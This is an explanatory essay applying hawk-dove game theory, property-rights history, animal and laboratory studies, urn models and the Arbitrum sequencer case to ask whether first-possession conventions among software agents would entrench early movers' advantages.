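# Whether first-possession conventions among AI agents would lock in early movers' advantages

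## What first-possession conventions are and what lock-in means

A first-possession convention is a shared expectation that whoever already holds a contested resource keeps it and everyone else gives way. Drivers follow one for parking spaces. Krier (2008), in *The Evolution of Property Rights*, notes that spiders, insects, birds and mammals commonly settle territorial disputes by letting the resident win. Software agents that compete for resources on behalf of different users could also come to follow such a convention. It would spare them much conflict, and it would favour the agents that arrived first. How long those agents stay ahead depends on what persists once they are in place and why the others keep giving way.

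### Two agents and one hour of computing time

Suppose two software agents, working for different users, want the same reserved hour on a computing cluster, and only one job can run in that hour. Each agent can yield or fight for the slot, for example by repeatedly cancelling the other's booking until one of the jobs crashes. The slot is worth V to the agent that gets it. If both fight, each has an even chance of winning, and the loser suffers damage worth C. If one fights and the other yields, the fighter gets V and the other gets nothing but suffers no damage. If both yield, each has an even chance of getting the slot without any damage, so the expected value for each is V/2.

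This is the hawk-dove game. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976), in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*, used these payoffs to study fights between animals, and measured both the prize and the injury in expected offspring. For software the unit could be money or finished work; the reasoning is the same. With V = 4 and C = 10, an agent earns the following:

| | The other fights | The other yields |
|---|---|---|
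| **It fights** | (4 − 10)/2 = −3 | 4 |
| **It yields** | 0 | 4/2 = 2 |

An agent does best to fight an opponent that will yield and to yield to one that will fight. In a large population whose members meet at random and cannot tell one another apart, the better move therefore depends on how common fighting is. If members fight 20% of the time, fighting earns 2.6 on average and yielding earns 1.6, so agents that learn from experience will fight more. If they fight 60% of the time, fighting earns −0.2 and yielding earns 0.8, so they will fight less. Both moves earn an average of 1.2 when the share of fighting is V/C, which is 40% here.

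Fights destroy the rest of the value. Two fighters meet in 16% of encounters (0.4 × 0.4), and one of them loses 10 each time, so the average encounter destroys 1.6 of the 4 on offer. That leaves 2.4 for the two agents, or an average of 1.2 each.

Now suppose both agents can see which of them holds the booking. The holder is the incumbent, and the agent that arrives afterwards is the latecomer. If everyone is ready to fight as incumbent but yields as latecomer, the incumbent gets 4, the latecomer gets 0, and no fight takes place. An agent that is in each role half the time averages 2 instead of 1.2. The pair can never get more than 4 between them, so no other arrangement could give both a higher average.

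Biologists call this rule the Bourgeois strategy. Krier quotes John Maynard Smith's wording from 1982, "if owner, play Hawk; if intruder, play Dove." The rule needs no outside enforcement because neither side gains by breaking it alone. A latecomer that fights will face an incumbent that fights back, so it expects −3 instead of the 0 it would get by yielding. An incumbent that yields will face a latecomer that also yields, so it has an even chance at the 4 it would otherwise be certain to get, and expects 2.

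All this assumes that an agent loses more from a lost fight than it gains from winning the slot. If the slot were worth 12 and a lost fight still lowered its payoff by 10, a latecomer would expect 1 from fighting an incumbent and 0 from backing down, so latecomers would no longer have a reason to follow the rule.

### Possession as a shared signal

Game theorists' most familiar term for a self-sustaining pattern of behaviour is the Nash equilibrium, a combination of actions in which each player's action is a best response to the others, meaning that it gives that player the highest payoff given what they expect the others to do. Fabbri, Rizzolli and Maruotti (2020), in *Possession is Nine-Tenths of the Law*, count three Nash equilibria in the hawk-dove game. In one, the first player fights and the second yields. In another, the roles are reversed. In the third, both choose at random, which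 in the computing example means fighting 40% of the time. The first two equilibria waste nothing, but two strangers who look exactly alike cannot tell which of them is supposed to yield.

An evolutionarily stable strategy is a stricter idea that applies to whole populations. A strategy is evolutionarily stable if, once everybody follows it, a rare agent that does something else cannot do better. Maynard Smith and Parker give an exact test. The common strategy must either earn more against itself than the rare strategy earns against the common one, or earn the same and do better against the rare strategy than the rare strategy does against itself.

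When agents cannot see who holds what, the 40% mixture passes. Every strategy earns 1.2 against it, so the tie-break decides. An agent that always fights gets −3 against another of its kind, for instance, while the mixture loses only 1.2 against that same opponent. Make the roles visible and the mixture fails. Bourgeois agents also earn 1.2 against it, but they earn 2 against each other, and the mixture earns only 0.8 against them. They can spread from small numbers. Once they are everywhere, an agent that always fights averages 0.5 and one that always yields averages 1, both well short of 2. (The mirror convention, under which the holder yields and the newcomer takes over, passes the same test.)

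The two cases differ only in what the agents can see. The value of the slot and the penalty for losing a fight are the same in both. Aumann (1974), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, supplied the general idea, now called correlated equilibrium. Players observe some signal from outside the game, and each has a rule for what to do on seeing it. The rules form a correlated equilibrium if no player can gain by departing from its own rule while the others keep to theirs. Forges and Ray (2024), in a review of that paper, describe this as a Nash equilibrium of a larger game that combines the original game with the signalling device.

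A traffic light is an everyday example. It gives each driver a reason to expect cross traffic to obey it. That expectation is enough to make going on green and stopping on red each driver's best choice, even though the light doesn't change how much anyone wants to cross or how bad a collision would be.

Signals can do more than pick out one of the existing equilibria. In one of Aumann's examples, a device draws A, B or C with equal chances. One player learns only whether the draw was A, and the other only whether it was C. Each acts boldly when its letter is drawn and cautiously otherwise. They never both act boldly, because the draw cannot be both A and C. Their average payoff is 5 each, compared with about 4.67 in the best Nash equilibrium without the device.

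Possession is a cruder device, since both sides see the same thing, but it is enough for the hawk-dove game. Skyrms (2017), in *Evolution, Norms, and the Social Contract*, identifies fighting as owner and retreating as intruder as a correlated equilibrium in which both parties condition their actions on ownership. Both can see who holds the resource, so the holder expects the latecomer to yield and the latecomer expects the holder to fight.

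For this to work, both must read the signal the same way. If each believes itself the incumbent, both fight and each expects −3. In *Of the rules, which determine property*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, Hume tells of two Greek colonies that heard of a deserted city and each sent a messenger to claim it. The slower runner, seeing that he would lose the race, threw his spear into the gates before his rival arrived. The colonies then quarrelled over whose city it was, and Hume thought the question impossible to decide. The same problem might arise between two clusters whose booking ledgers disagree, but not within a cluster that has one ledger.

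Possession also differs from a traffic light in that a light runs on a timer that gives each road its turn, while possession depends on history, which may leave the same agent as the latecomer every time. The average of 2 came from assuming that each agent is the incumbent as often as the latecomer. Maynard Smith and Parker explicitly make a similar assumption in their model, where the genes that fix an animal's strategy are separate from whatever fixes its role, and individuals may find themselves in either role. Without this assumption, the rule is still an equilibrium, because an agent that is always the latecomer still has no better reply than to yield, even though it now averages 0.

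### Where the idea comes from

Hume described the main idea long before anyone had worked out the mathematics. He argued that it is in my interest to leave you in possession of your goods provided that you do the same for me, and that this mutual restraint needs no promise. He compared it to two men rowing a boat, who fall into a common stroke without agreeing to one. In a passage that Skyrms quotes, he wrote that the rule about possession "arises gradually, and acquires force by a slow progression."

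Krier contrasts this with the better-known story in Hobbes and Locke, in which people escape conflict over possessions by setting up a government. He thinks that story fails to explain how people who cannot cooperate over a common resource could cooperate well enough to found a state. Hume's account avoids the problem because nobody has to organise anything. Each person does what suits him, given what he expects others to do, and the expectations end up matching.

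Maynard Smith and Parker found that such a rule could settle contests even if it relied on a difference that affected neither the value of the prize nor the odds in a fight. Their example was the difference between "discoverer" and "late-comer". They conceded that real differences between animals probably always have some effect on one or the other, so they could not name a case with no effect at all, but they argued that the convention could work without such effects.

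The economist Robert Sugden brought the biological model back from animals to people. In *Property* (Sugden, 2005), he considers whether self-enforcing property rules could develop without formal law among individuals who care only for their own interests. As Krier explains, Sugden kept the structure of the biological model but replaced offspring with utility, and natural selection with imitation and learning. This is also the version that fits software agents, to the extent that they adjust their behaviour to what has worked.

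The model explains why latecomers yield, but not whether the incumbent deserves what it has. In the computing example, the incumbent has priority only because it booked a little earlier, which doesn't make it more deserving.

### What can persist

Lock-in is the persistence of an early advantage after its original cause has gone. For example, an agent may book an hour for an urgent job and keep the booking long after the job is done. The term covers three situations that are easily confused. An agent may keep a particular holding, such as one time slot. The same group of agents may continue to hold slots, even if the slots each one holds change. Or the rule itself may persist, so that agents still expect incumbents to keep what they hold. Any of these can last while the others do not.

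A rule can last longer than any of the holdings it protects. Sugden (1989), in *Spontaneous Order*, describes an unwritten rule about driftwood in a fishing village on the Yorkshire coast. The first person onto a stretch of shore after high tide could gather whatever driftwood he liked into piles and mark each as his with two stones on top. He lost his right to any pile he had not carried away after two more high tides. The rule persisted from storm to storm, although each claim lasted only a day or so. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone imagined even briefer rights in the earliest societies, where, in Krier's summary, a person's right to a thing taken from the common stock lasted only as long as the person was using it.

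The rule doesn't determine whether the same villagers got the wood every time. If luck and early rising decided who reached the shore first, different villagers would have got the wood at different times. But if one household lived right beside the best stretch of beach, it would have collected most of the wood year after year, without owning any pile for longer than two tides. The rule and the membership of the holding group would then both be locked in, though no individual holding would be.

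Membership can also persist without a first-possession rule. Maynard Smith and Parker observe that if animals settle contests by a fixed physical feature unrelated to fighting ability, such as skin colour, some animals will usually have the favoured role and others the unfavoured one. The same animals keep winning because the feature doesn't change, regardless of who arrived first. A first-possession rule might also entrench a group whose advantage outlasts the rule. If the operator of the cluster replaced bookings with an auction for each hour, agents that had earned money from their early slots could outbid the rest and keep holding the slots.

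Holdings, for their part, can survive the rule that created them, and Hume gives a clear instance. When people first form a society, he supposes, the natural way to divide things up is for everyone to keep what he has at that moment. Yet he thought it would be "pernicious" to go on applying that rule afterwards, because it would rule out restitution and reward every theft. Once society is established, title should depend on other things, chiefly on who possessed the object first. So people drop the founding rule, and the holdings it handed out remain. (In the hawk-dove game the distinction does not arise. Only current possession counts there, and current and first possession come to the same thing until somebody takes something by force.)

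Hume also wrote that a title that is clear today will seem obscure in fifty years, even if the facts behind it can still be proved. Long possession then comes to count as a title in its own right. This is lock-in in the strict sense, where the original justification no longer matters and the holder keeps the property because they have had it for so long.

In the opposite case, the rule stays the same but a holding changes hands, as in ordinary buying and selling. Hume complains in *Of the transference of property by consent* that rules of possession "depend very much on chance", so people often end up with things that suit them badly. In the computing example, suppose the slot is worth 4 to the incumbent but 8 to the latecomer. A latecomer that fights an incumbent now expects (8 − 10)/2 = −1, which is still worse than the 0 it gets by yielding, so it yields, and the hour goes to the agent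 with less use for it. Hume's remedy is to let the holder transfer the thing by consent. At any price between 4 and 8, both agents are better off, and the slot goes to the agent that values it more. The incumbent gives up the slot but receives a payment of at least 4, which it owes entirely to having arrived first and can spend on the next slot.

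## Why possession comes to decide contests

In the computing example, the mirror convention, under which incumbents yield and latecomers fight, is as stable as first possession and avoids fights just as well. Maynard Smith and Parker called it "paradoxical", but their payoffs don't make it less likely than first possession.

The mirror convention is far less common in nature than first possession. Fabbri and colleagues cite a survey by Kokko and others of 100 papers on animal contests, which found 84 species that follow first possession and only one that follows its mirror. Each proposed explanation for this difference adds something that the basic model leaves out, and not all of these additions would carry over to software.

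### Handing the resource back and forth

Suppose the same two agents compete for the same slot every day. Under the mirror convention, the incumbent hands the slot over, becomes the latecomer, and takes it back the next time. Biologists call this infinite regress. The argument is that nobody would hold the resource long enough to benefit from it. Fabbri and colleagues trace this argument to Mesterton-Gibbons in 1992 and describe it as the best-known explanation for why the mirror convention is rare.

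The strength of this argument depends on how much is lost in each handover. Suppose that after each meeting the two agents meet again with probability w = 0.9, so they can expect 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 meetings in all. If handovers lost nothing, the slot would produce 4 a day, or 40 over ten days, under both the mirror convention and first possession, but the mirror convention would divide the proceeds more evenly.

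Now suppose each new holder loses 1 by loading its data. Ten handovers then lose 10, a quarter of everything the slot produces, but neither agent can avoid this by changing only its own behaviour. A latecomer that takes the slot still gains 3, and an incumbent that resists still gets into a fight worth −3 on average. The mirror convention breaks down only if each new holder loses more than 4 by loading its data, because a latecomer then does better to leave the slot alone.

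Mesterton-Gibbons and Sherratt's full model of infinite regress, published in 2014, includes separate costs for taking up ownership and for giving it up. They found that first possession becomes the only stable convention once w and the cost of fighting both exceed thresholds that depend on those two costs. Otherwise the mirror convention can survive despite the waste. In such models, some latecomers may also give way while others fight, and the share that gives way can grow from zero as repeat meetings become more likely and fights more costly.

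Mesterton-Gibbons, Karabiyik and Sherratt (2014) found in *The Iterated Hawk–Dove Game Revisited* that confusion over who holds a resource can help first possession, despite the fights it causes. In their model, intruders sometimes mistook themselves for owners, as might happen in nature when the real owner has left for a while. In a single contest, such mistakes could widen the range of conditions under which first possession is stable. In repeated contests, they allowed it to evolve in cases where owners would otherwise have needed a better chance of winning fights. Mesterton-Gibbons and colleagues still doubted that confusion could fully explain why the mirror convention is so rare. Among agents on a cluster with one accurate ledger, this confusion would not arise, so it could not help first possession.

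### When the incumbent has more to lose

A simpler explanation is that the two sides don't value the resource equally. When both valued the slot at 4, fighting was the better choice as long as the other side fought less than 40% of the time (V/C). Suppose the slot is still worth 4 to latecomers but 6 to incumbents, which have already loaded their data. Then incumbents do better to fight unless latecomers fight more than 60% of the time, while latecomers do better to yield once incumbents fight more than 40% of the time.

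If everyone starts out fighting half the time, incumbents will learn to fight more and latecomers will learn to yield, so the population ends up with first possession. Fewer starting points now lead to the mirror convention, in which incumbents yield to latecomers, but a population that already follows it will stay there because an incumbent that fights a latecomer who won't yield expects a payoff of (6 − 10)/2 = −2.

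Fabbri and colleagues review several reasons why a holder might value a resource more than an intruder does. An animal that has settled on a territory has learned where the food is and come to terms with its neighbours. If it loses the territory, it must do both again elsewhere, whereas an intruder must do both wherever it settles. Gintis, an economist, pointed to the endowment effect, people's tendency to value a thing more once they have it. He argued that holders will therefore put more effort into defending a thing than intruders put into taking it. Eswaran and Neary made a similar argument about things that people have worked to produce.

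Owners may win contests because they care more or fight better, which would give intruders a reason to back down that doesn't depend on a shared expectation. These explanations weaken the idea that possession settles contests purely by convention.

Research on the speckled wood butterfly shows how hard it is to tell the two apart. Males perch in pools of sunlight on the forest floor and wait for females. In a field experiment published in 1978, Davies netted the owner of a sunspot, waited until another male had moved in, and then released the first one. The new owner won every time, after a brief interaction. A few minutes of possession seemed enough to reverse the outcome between the same two males, as we would expect if the males followed a pure convention.

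Later work did not support this, according to Leimar and McNamara (2023) in *Game theory in biology*. In field observations of the same species, an owner that left its sunspot and returned to find another male there typically won it back after an aerial contest. In a large outdoor cage, males that had recently met females near a territory persisted longer in contests over it, which improved their chances of winning. Leimar and McNamara conclude that owners usually win because they are stronger or value winning more. The count of 84 species to one is weak evidence that animals follow a convention, since stronger or more motivated owners would produce the same pattern.

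### People with nothing extra at stake

A laboratory experiment can remove these advantages. Fabbri and colleagues had 474 people, mostly students at a university in Rome, play a hawk-dove game for money in which possession had no effect on the payoffs. Participants played 30 rounds in groups of six, each round against a randomly chosen member of their group. The prize was 50 tokens, worth one euro. If both players fought, each lost 25 tokens on average. If both yielded, they shared the prize at some cost and each got 15. The instructions never used the words "property" or "possession".

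The five versions of the experiment differed in what happened just before each contest:

| Version | How the two players came to differ | What set them apart |
|---|---|---|
| Gift | The computer chose one at random | Holding the 50 tokens |
| Labor | One did better at a tedious task with on-screen sliders | Holding the 50 tokens |
| Treasure Trove | One was first to find and enter a hidden code | Holding the 50 tokens |
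| Master Red | One was first to find and enter a hidden code | A colour label |
| Lucky Red | The computer chose at random | A colour label |

In all three versions with possession, first possession emerged as the convention, and the mirror convention never did. With random colours, only one of the 15 groups showed clear coordination, although a rule such as "red fights, blue yields" would have worked just as well. So participants did not treat every visible difference as an equally good signal.

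How they had come by the tokens also mattered. After adjustment for personal characteristics such as age and attitude to risk, the odds that a holder would fight were about 39% lower in Gift than in Labor. Players without the tokens were about equally willing to yield in both. Master Red is the most revealing version, because nobody held anything before the contest, yet pairs coordinated about as often as in Treasure Trove and significantly more often than in Gift. Having visibly won something seems to have been a better signal than holding something by luck. (An earlier working paper by Fabbri and colleagues reported that without merit or possession, players coordinated on a "bullying" equilibrium with very unequal outcomes.)

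The equal payoffs ruled out differences in fighting strength or in the money at stake, but not the endowment effect, which Fabbri and colleagues regard as a possible cause of their results. They also acknowledge that possession, unlike colours, may carry cultural meaning, and that upbringing may have inclined their participants to respect it. They cite studies of young children as a sign that this disposition is partly innate, but their own experiment could not separate innate from learned influences.

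### One holder and several rivals

The contests so far have had two players, but several latecomers may want the same slot. Wood (2015), in *Informal property rights as stable conventions in hawk-dove games with many players*, studied contests in which several players share one label, such as "non-holder", and fewer share the other. He found that when fighting causes large losses, the convention that favours the label with fewer players is stochastically stable, meaning that the population follows it almost all the time in the long run when deviations are rare. Because there is only one holder, this convention is first possession. When fighting causes only small losses, the opposite convention is stochastically stable.

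In the computing example, suppose three latecomers want the incumbent's slot, which is again worth 4 to everyone. If several agents fight, one of them wins the slot and each of the others loses 10. Under first possession, the incumbent fights and the latecomers yield, so nothing is lost. Under the mirror convention, the incumbent steps aside, but the latecomers still have to settle which of them gets the slot, and nothing visible distinguishes them. If all three choose at random in the way that suits them best, each fights about 27% of the time, and two or more of them clash in about 18% of contests. First possession avoids this problem because there is only one incumbent. The mirror convention is therefore more wasteful than first possession, and fewer deviations are enough to dislodge it.

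If the slot is instead worth 10 and the penalty for losing a fight drops to 4, a latecomer that challenges the incumbent alone expects (10 − 4)/2 = 3, so latecomers no longer have reason to respect possession. If all three latecomers fight, each still expects (10 − 8)/3, or about 0.67. An incumbent that joined them as a fourth fighter would expect (10 − 12)/4 = −0.5, so it does better to give up the slot. The number of latecomers worked against them when the penalty was higher, but here it deters the incumbent from fighting.

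This could matter for software because an animal may die of its wounds, while an agent whose booking request fails might lose only a fraction of a second. If so, a crowd of latecomers would have little reason to hold back, and Wood's result does not suggest that they would learn to.

### When agents can choose whom to challenge

The models above match rivals at random or pair the same two repeatedly. Software agents may instead be able to choose among many servers or sellers and return to those where they did well. *Conflict and Convention in Dynamic Networks* (Foley, Forber and colleagues, 2018) simulated agents with this freedom, and the agents usually adopted the mirror convention.

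In each round of the simulation, every agent picked another to visit, and the two played a hawk-dove game. Each agent kept separate scores for fighting and yielding as a host, for fighting and yielding as a visitor, and for each agent it could visit. It chose options with probability proportional to their scores, then added its payoff to the score of the option it had used. Old scores fell by 1% with each update, and in the main runs agents made 1% of their choices at random. A host could learn how to treat visitors but could not choose who visited.

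When agents visited one another at random and the payoffs favoured neither role, the runs split evenly between first possession and the mirror convention. Once agents could learn whom to visit, the mirror convention became by far the most common result. It remained common when the payoffs moderately favoured first possession, and the same pattern appeared in populations of 20 to 2,000 agents.

The mirror convention, in which visitors fight and hosts yield, can spread because hosts that yield attract visitors. Suppose one agent happens to yield slightly more often than the rest when hosting. Visitors do well there, so they come back and learn to fight when they visit. The host meets more and more aggressive visitors and learns to yield to them. When it visits others, it may find another host that yields, and then it learns to fight as a visitor too. It now follows the mirror convention, and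 the rest of the population soon picks it up. An aggressive host doesn't attract visitors in this way, because they learn to stay away.

This process depends on losses being mild. Foley and colleagues point out that their hosts either keep their territory after giving way or can find another without severe loss. The model has no shortage of territories, and no loss is heavy enough to make an agent drop out. In the computing example, an incumbent that yields loses the hour, and if there is only one cluster it has nowhere else to go. The simulation is closer to a market with many interchangeable servers, where an agent loses little by giving up its place in one queue.

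Foley and colleagues conclude that territorial behaviour is widespread because territories are valuable in themselves, not because it is a convenient way to avoid fights. *Convention and the Origins of Ownership (2022)* develops this into a dilemma. When little is at stake, respect for ownership would be a true convention, but it rarely evolves. When much is at stake, it becomes the dominant pattern but loses its conventional character. To resolve this, the paper proposes that ownership norms can start for non-conventional reasons and become conventional later. For example, an incumbent might at first keep its slot because moving its data would be expensive, and later, when moving is cheap, keep it only because everyone expects it to.

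### What would lead AI agents to first possession

Among agents that learn only from their own results, possession is most likely to come to decide contests when the resource is scarce and hard to hand over. An example would be a cluster with one reliable ledger, jobs that take hours to set up, several agents waiting for each slot, and no other cluster within reach. A challenger that failed to take a slot would also have to lose more than the slot is worth, perhaps because the cluster suspends its account. In this setting, the incumbent has more to lose than any latecomer, and the latecomers would get in one another's way if it stepped aside. The agents would not need a concept of ownership. In a simulation by Foley and colleagues, learners with no beliefs about one another still arrived at stable conventions.

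If jobs were short, retries were easy and many servers were equivalent, the same kind of agents would have much less reason to respect possession. They would learn which incumbents give way and keep challenging them. This could produce the opposite convention, in which incumbents yield to challengers, or constant challenges if failed attempts had almost no consequences.

Agents built on language models have learned from human writing, in which respect for possession is common. The participants in the Rome experiment also had prior exposure to that convention, and they favoured holders over intruders even though the payoffs gave them no reason to. Experiments on the models themselves would have to test whether they make similar judgments about ownership. If they do, they might expect incumbents to fight and latecomers to yield from the start, and where both conventions are stable, that expectation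 could settle which one they follow.

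## How arriving first becomes a lasting advantage

Once a population follows first possession, an agent's earnings depend on how often it is the incumbent. If luck decides who books first each day, the two agents in the computing example each hold the slot about half the time, and both gain from the convention. If the same agents hold the slots every day, the convention still prevents fights, but those agents get the benefit.

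### How often an agent must hold the slot to gain

Let q be the share of its contests in which an agent is the incumbent. It earns V when it holds the slot and nothing when it yields, so it averages qV. Without a convention, when agents cannot see who holds what, each earns (V/2)(1 − V/C), which is the 1.2 of the running example. The convention therefore leaves an agent at least as well off only if

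q ≥ (1 − V/C)/2,

which is 0.3 when V = 4 and C = 10. An agent with q = 0.9 averages 3.6, and an agent with q = 0.1 averages 0.4. Ending the fights saves the two of them 1.6 per contest, yet the second is 0.8 worse off than it was when they fought, because the first is 2.4 better off.

The threshold rises as fights become more damaging. If the loser of a fight lost 100 instead of 10, agents without a convention would fight only 4% of the time and would average 1.92, so an agent would need to be the incumbent in at least 48% of its contests to gain. When fights are very damaging, agents avoid most of them even without a convention, so adding one prevents little waste and mainly determines who gets the slots.

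An agent that always arrives late still does best by yielding, even though it would average 1.2 if no agent could tell who held the slot. Its compliance is therefore not evidence that the convention benefits it.

### Seats on a bus

First possession can also be the equal rule. Hwang, Naidu and Bowles (2017), in *Social Conflict and the Evolution of Unequal Conventions*, model two groups whose members meet in pairs and get nothing unless both follow the same convention. One of their examples is bus seating in the segregated American South. Under the unequal convention, black passengers gave up their seats to white passengers. Under the equal alternative, whoever reaches a seat first keeps it. Black passengers would do better under that rule and white passengers worse, but neither could switch alone. In the model, a white passenger who respected order of arrival while everyone else followed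 segregation would hold up the bus, as would a black passenger who stayed in his seat.

First-come seating on a bus is fairly equal because passengers give up their seats at the end of the ride, and someone else may board first the next day. If whoever took a seat on the bus's first day of service owned it permanently, seats would still go to the first to arrive, but the longer possession would leave everyone who started riding later standing.

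*The Rule of First Possession and the Design of the Law* (Lueck 1995) distinguishes possessing a whole stock from possessing a one-time flow from it. A farmer who claims a field gets every future harvest, while a fisherman who lands a fish has only that fish. A one-hour booking is a flow, but a booking that renews daily until the holder cancels it is much closer to a stock.

Short possession doesn't guarantee equality, however. Passengers who board at the depot find a seat every morning, while those who board at the last stop before town rarely do. Sugden's driftwood rule also favored people who could regularly arrive first. A faster connection gives a software agent the same advantage.

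### When holdings attract more holdings

Durable possession preserves a lead and can also help it grow. An incumbent can spend its earnings from one slot on the next, or reuse data it has already loaded. Early sellers would get a similar boost if buying agents tended to accept the first offer they received, as language models have done in experiments.

Mathematicians study this kind of growth with urn models. In the original version, someone draws a ball at random from an urn and puts it back along with another of the same colour, so the common colour becomes more likely to grow. Gottfried and Grosskinsky (2023), in *Asymptotics of generalized Pólya urns with non-linear feedback*, analyse a broad family of such models, which the economist Brian Arthur had applied to competing technologies. (The more people drive electric cars, for instance, the more charging stations there are, and the more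 attractive an electric car becomes to the next buyer.)

For the cluster, suppose that new permanent slots appear one at a time. The chance that an agent takes the next one is proportional to the number it already holds, raised to a power g. If the early mover has 2 slots and the latecomer has 1, the early mover's chance is 2^g/(2^g + 1). The outcome depends on g as follows:

| Feedback | Early mover's chance of the next slot | What happens in the long run |
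|---|---|---|
| g = 0.5 | 59% | The shares become equal |
| g = 1 | 67% | The shares settle at a lasting but random division, and the early mover has the larger one 75% of the time |
| g = 2 | 80% | One agent takes every slot after some point, and it is the early mover about 88% of the time |

The 75% can be worked out by hand. When g = 1, the early mover wins neither of the next two slots with probability 1/3 × 2/4 = 1/6, both with probability 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/2, and exactly one with the remaining 1/3. The chances of zero, one and two wins are therefore in the ratio 1 : 2 : 3. The same pattern holds for any number of slots n, with the chance of k wins equal to 2(k + 1)/((n + 1)(n + 2)). As n grows, the probability that the early mover's final share is below a fraction x approaches x². The early mover therefore ends up with less than half the slots in (1/2)² = 25% of cases and more than half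 in the other 75%. It finishes with over 90% of the slots 19% of the time, while the latecomer does so 1% of the time.

On average the early mover's share stays at two-thirds, so proportional growth preserves its lead without enlarging it. But the first few draws largely settle the final share, and a lead is much safer once holdings are large. If the agents start with 2 slots and 1, the next slot moves the early mover's share to either 75% or 50%. If they start with 200 and 100, the ratio is the same, but the next slot moves the share by less than half a percentage point, and the latecomer has practically no chance of ever catching up.

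When g is below 1, the shares eventually even out wherever they start, because the leader's chance of winning the next slot is smaller than its current share. But this can take an extremely long time. At g = 0.9, a result that Gottfried and Grosskinsky quote implies that the gap between the shares eventually shrinks in proportion to the number of slots raised to the power −0.1, so halving the gap takes about a thousand times as many slots. For any g above one half, the lead eventually stops changing hands, and one agent holds the most slots from then on, even as its percentage lead shrinks. A cluster may therefore stay very unequal for as long as anyone uses it, even if the model predicts equal shares in the limit.

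When g is above 1, a lead helps an agent get further ahead, until one agent takes every new slot. Either agent can win, but the chance of the agent that starts behind winning falls exponentially as the starting numbers grow.

All this assumes equally able agents. Suppose instead that the latecomer is 10% better, meaning its chance gets an extra factor of 1.1. When g is exactly 1, Gottfried and Grosskinsky's results imply that the latecomer's share will approach 100% no matter how far behind it started. This again takes a long time, because the latecomer's holdings must grow about two-thousandfold each time the ratio of the incumbent's holdings to its own halves. A less able agent that started first can keep its lead permanently only if g is above 1, meaning feedback is more than proportional.

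Nobody knows what g would be for AI agents, and Gottfried and Grosskinsky concede that feedback functions can barely be measured in real systems. The model also assumes that agents never give up a slot, so expiring leases would weaken its predictions.

### Paying to be first

If an early slot leads to more slots, agents will spend money to get it. Haddock (1986), in *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing*, illustrates the consequences with an example adapted from a 1968 paper by the economist Yoram Barzel. Some farmers in the East could move to an unclaimed plot in the West that has room for one farm. Their labour and equipment produce 200 a year in the East. On the western plot, they would produce less than 200 a year until a certain year, 200 in that year, and 10 more each year after that. The best plan is therefore for nobody to move before that year.

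Under first possession, a farmer who waits that long will find the plot taken. Moving a year early loses him only 10 in output and secures all the later gains, so somebody will do it. Someone else will then move two years early to beat him. At an interest rate of 10%, the later gains are worth 1,100 in the year when the move first makes sense. Moving ten years early loses exactly 1,100 in output, with interest, so the farmer moves then. The land at that point yields half of what he was producing in the East, and the losses from moving early cancel the whole benefit of the new farm. Software agents in the same position would book hours long before they had any jobs to run in them.

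Competitors can also race by spending on speed. *Buying Time* (Mamageishvili, Kelkar and colleagues, 2023) analyses two traders who must each invest in faster connections before they know what an opportunity will be worth. The one that invests more wins, and neither gets its investment back. If the expected prize is 4 and both can afford to compete, each picks an amount at random between 0 and 4. A trader that spends 1 wins a quarter of the time, so its expected winnings are also 1, and it would break even in the same way at any other amount in the range. On average each trader spends 2, so together they spend the entire expected prize.

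In such a race, the winner holds the resource but on average has gained nothing, because it used up as much value in winning as the resource provides. Holdings are therefore more unequal than gains. This does not help an agent created after the race, which had no chance to enter it.

The result changes if one trader has less money. If the weaker trader can spend at most 1, then in the equilibrium that *Buying Time* describes, it stays out of the race three-quarters of the time, while the stronger trader usually spends just enough to match that limit. The stronger trader wins about 97% of the races. After spending, it keeps an average of 3 from the prize of 4, and the weaker trader keeps an average of nothing. The stronger trader's average gain equals the prize minus its rival's budget, so once it has more money than its rival, adding to its lead does not help. If the rival could spend 3.9,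 the stronger trader would keep only 0.1 on average.

The same principle applies to differences in cost. Bouckaert (1999), in *Original Assignment of Private Property*, summarises Lueck's argument that a race need not destroy the whole value of a resource, as long as the claimant with the lowest costs has a clear advantage over the next lowest. Differences among the other claimants matter little because they are unlikely to compete. If the gap is wide enough, the leader can claim the resource at a sensible time, almost as if it had no rivals. A first-possession rule thus wastes least when one party is well ahead from the start, which is also when that party gains most.

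Allowing agents to claim only flows would not remove the waste. Bouckaert gives the example of a river that nobody has locked in and anyone may draw from. Fifty users would make a combined profit of 2,500, but newcomers keep arriving as long as they can make a profit, until there are ninety users and none of them makes any.

A rush to claim a resource does not always waste its value. *The Economics of First Possession Rights to a Heterogeneous Resource*, a study of water rights in the American West, describes how first possession produced a hierarchy of rights with different values. It argues that the rush for water need not have destroyed the gains, because claimants knew equally little about which sites were best and each claim gave later claimants information. The rights later became the basis for trade in water and for investment in dams and canals. If this is correct, first possession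 can lock in an unequal distribution without much waste.

Once someone holds a resource, there are reasons to leave it with them. Haddock opposes first possession as a way of allocating new resources, but he would generally enforce an established title however the owner got it. What claimants spent on the race is already gone, and a secure owner can invest. Users who do well under the existing rule may also resist changing it. *Endogenous First-Possession Property Rights in Open-Access Resources*, an essay from the *Iowa Law Review*, considers oil fields and fisheries that anyone may enter. The most efficient users find the best spots, build up skills suited to them and earn good returns, while those who earn little want a new rule. The low earners could in principle pay the others to accept one, but the essay argues that they would offer less than the successful users would demand.

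### Automated traders on Arbitrum

Software already races to be first on Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions cheaply and settles them on the Ethereum blockchain. A single operator's system, called the sequencer, orders the transactions, and until April 2025 it ordered them by arrival time. Arrival order mattered most to automated traders that profit from price gaps. When a token's price moves on a large exchange such as Binance, prices on Arbitrum's exchanges take a moment to catch up, and the first trader to reach those exchanges takes the gain. Each gap disappears as soon as someone uses it, so no trader holds anything for long, but a trader with a faster connection can be first repeatedly.

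Arbitrum's sequencer announced new transactions to its subscribers in random order, so traders opened thousands of connections each to improve their chances of hearing early. *Thoughts on Arbitrum's Proposal to Score Connections by PoW*, a post on Arbitrum's research forum, reports that the network was serving 100,000 to 150,000 connections at a time. Its developers proposed giving priority to the 25 subscribers with the best answers to a computational puzzle that had no other use. The post roughly estimates that traders were making $5–20 million a year, and objects that under the proposal they would spend much of it on graphics chips and electricity. It argues that the network should sell them priority instead and put the money to use.

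Selling priority would also affect who could win later races. Under first-come, first-served ordering, traders keep their profits and probably invest them in still faster access, as Fritsch, Silva and colleagues (2024) note in *MEV Capture Through Time-Advantaged Arbitrage*. The urn model describes this kind of feedback. *Buying Time* proposed letting traders bid for a better place in the queue, and predicted that they would spend as much as before, but mostly on bids that the network could collect.

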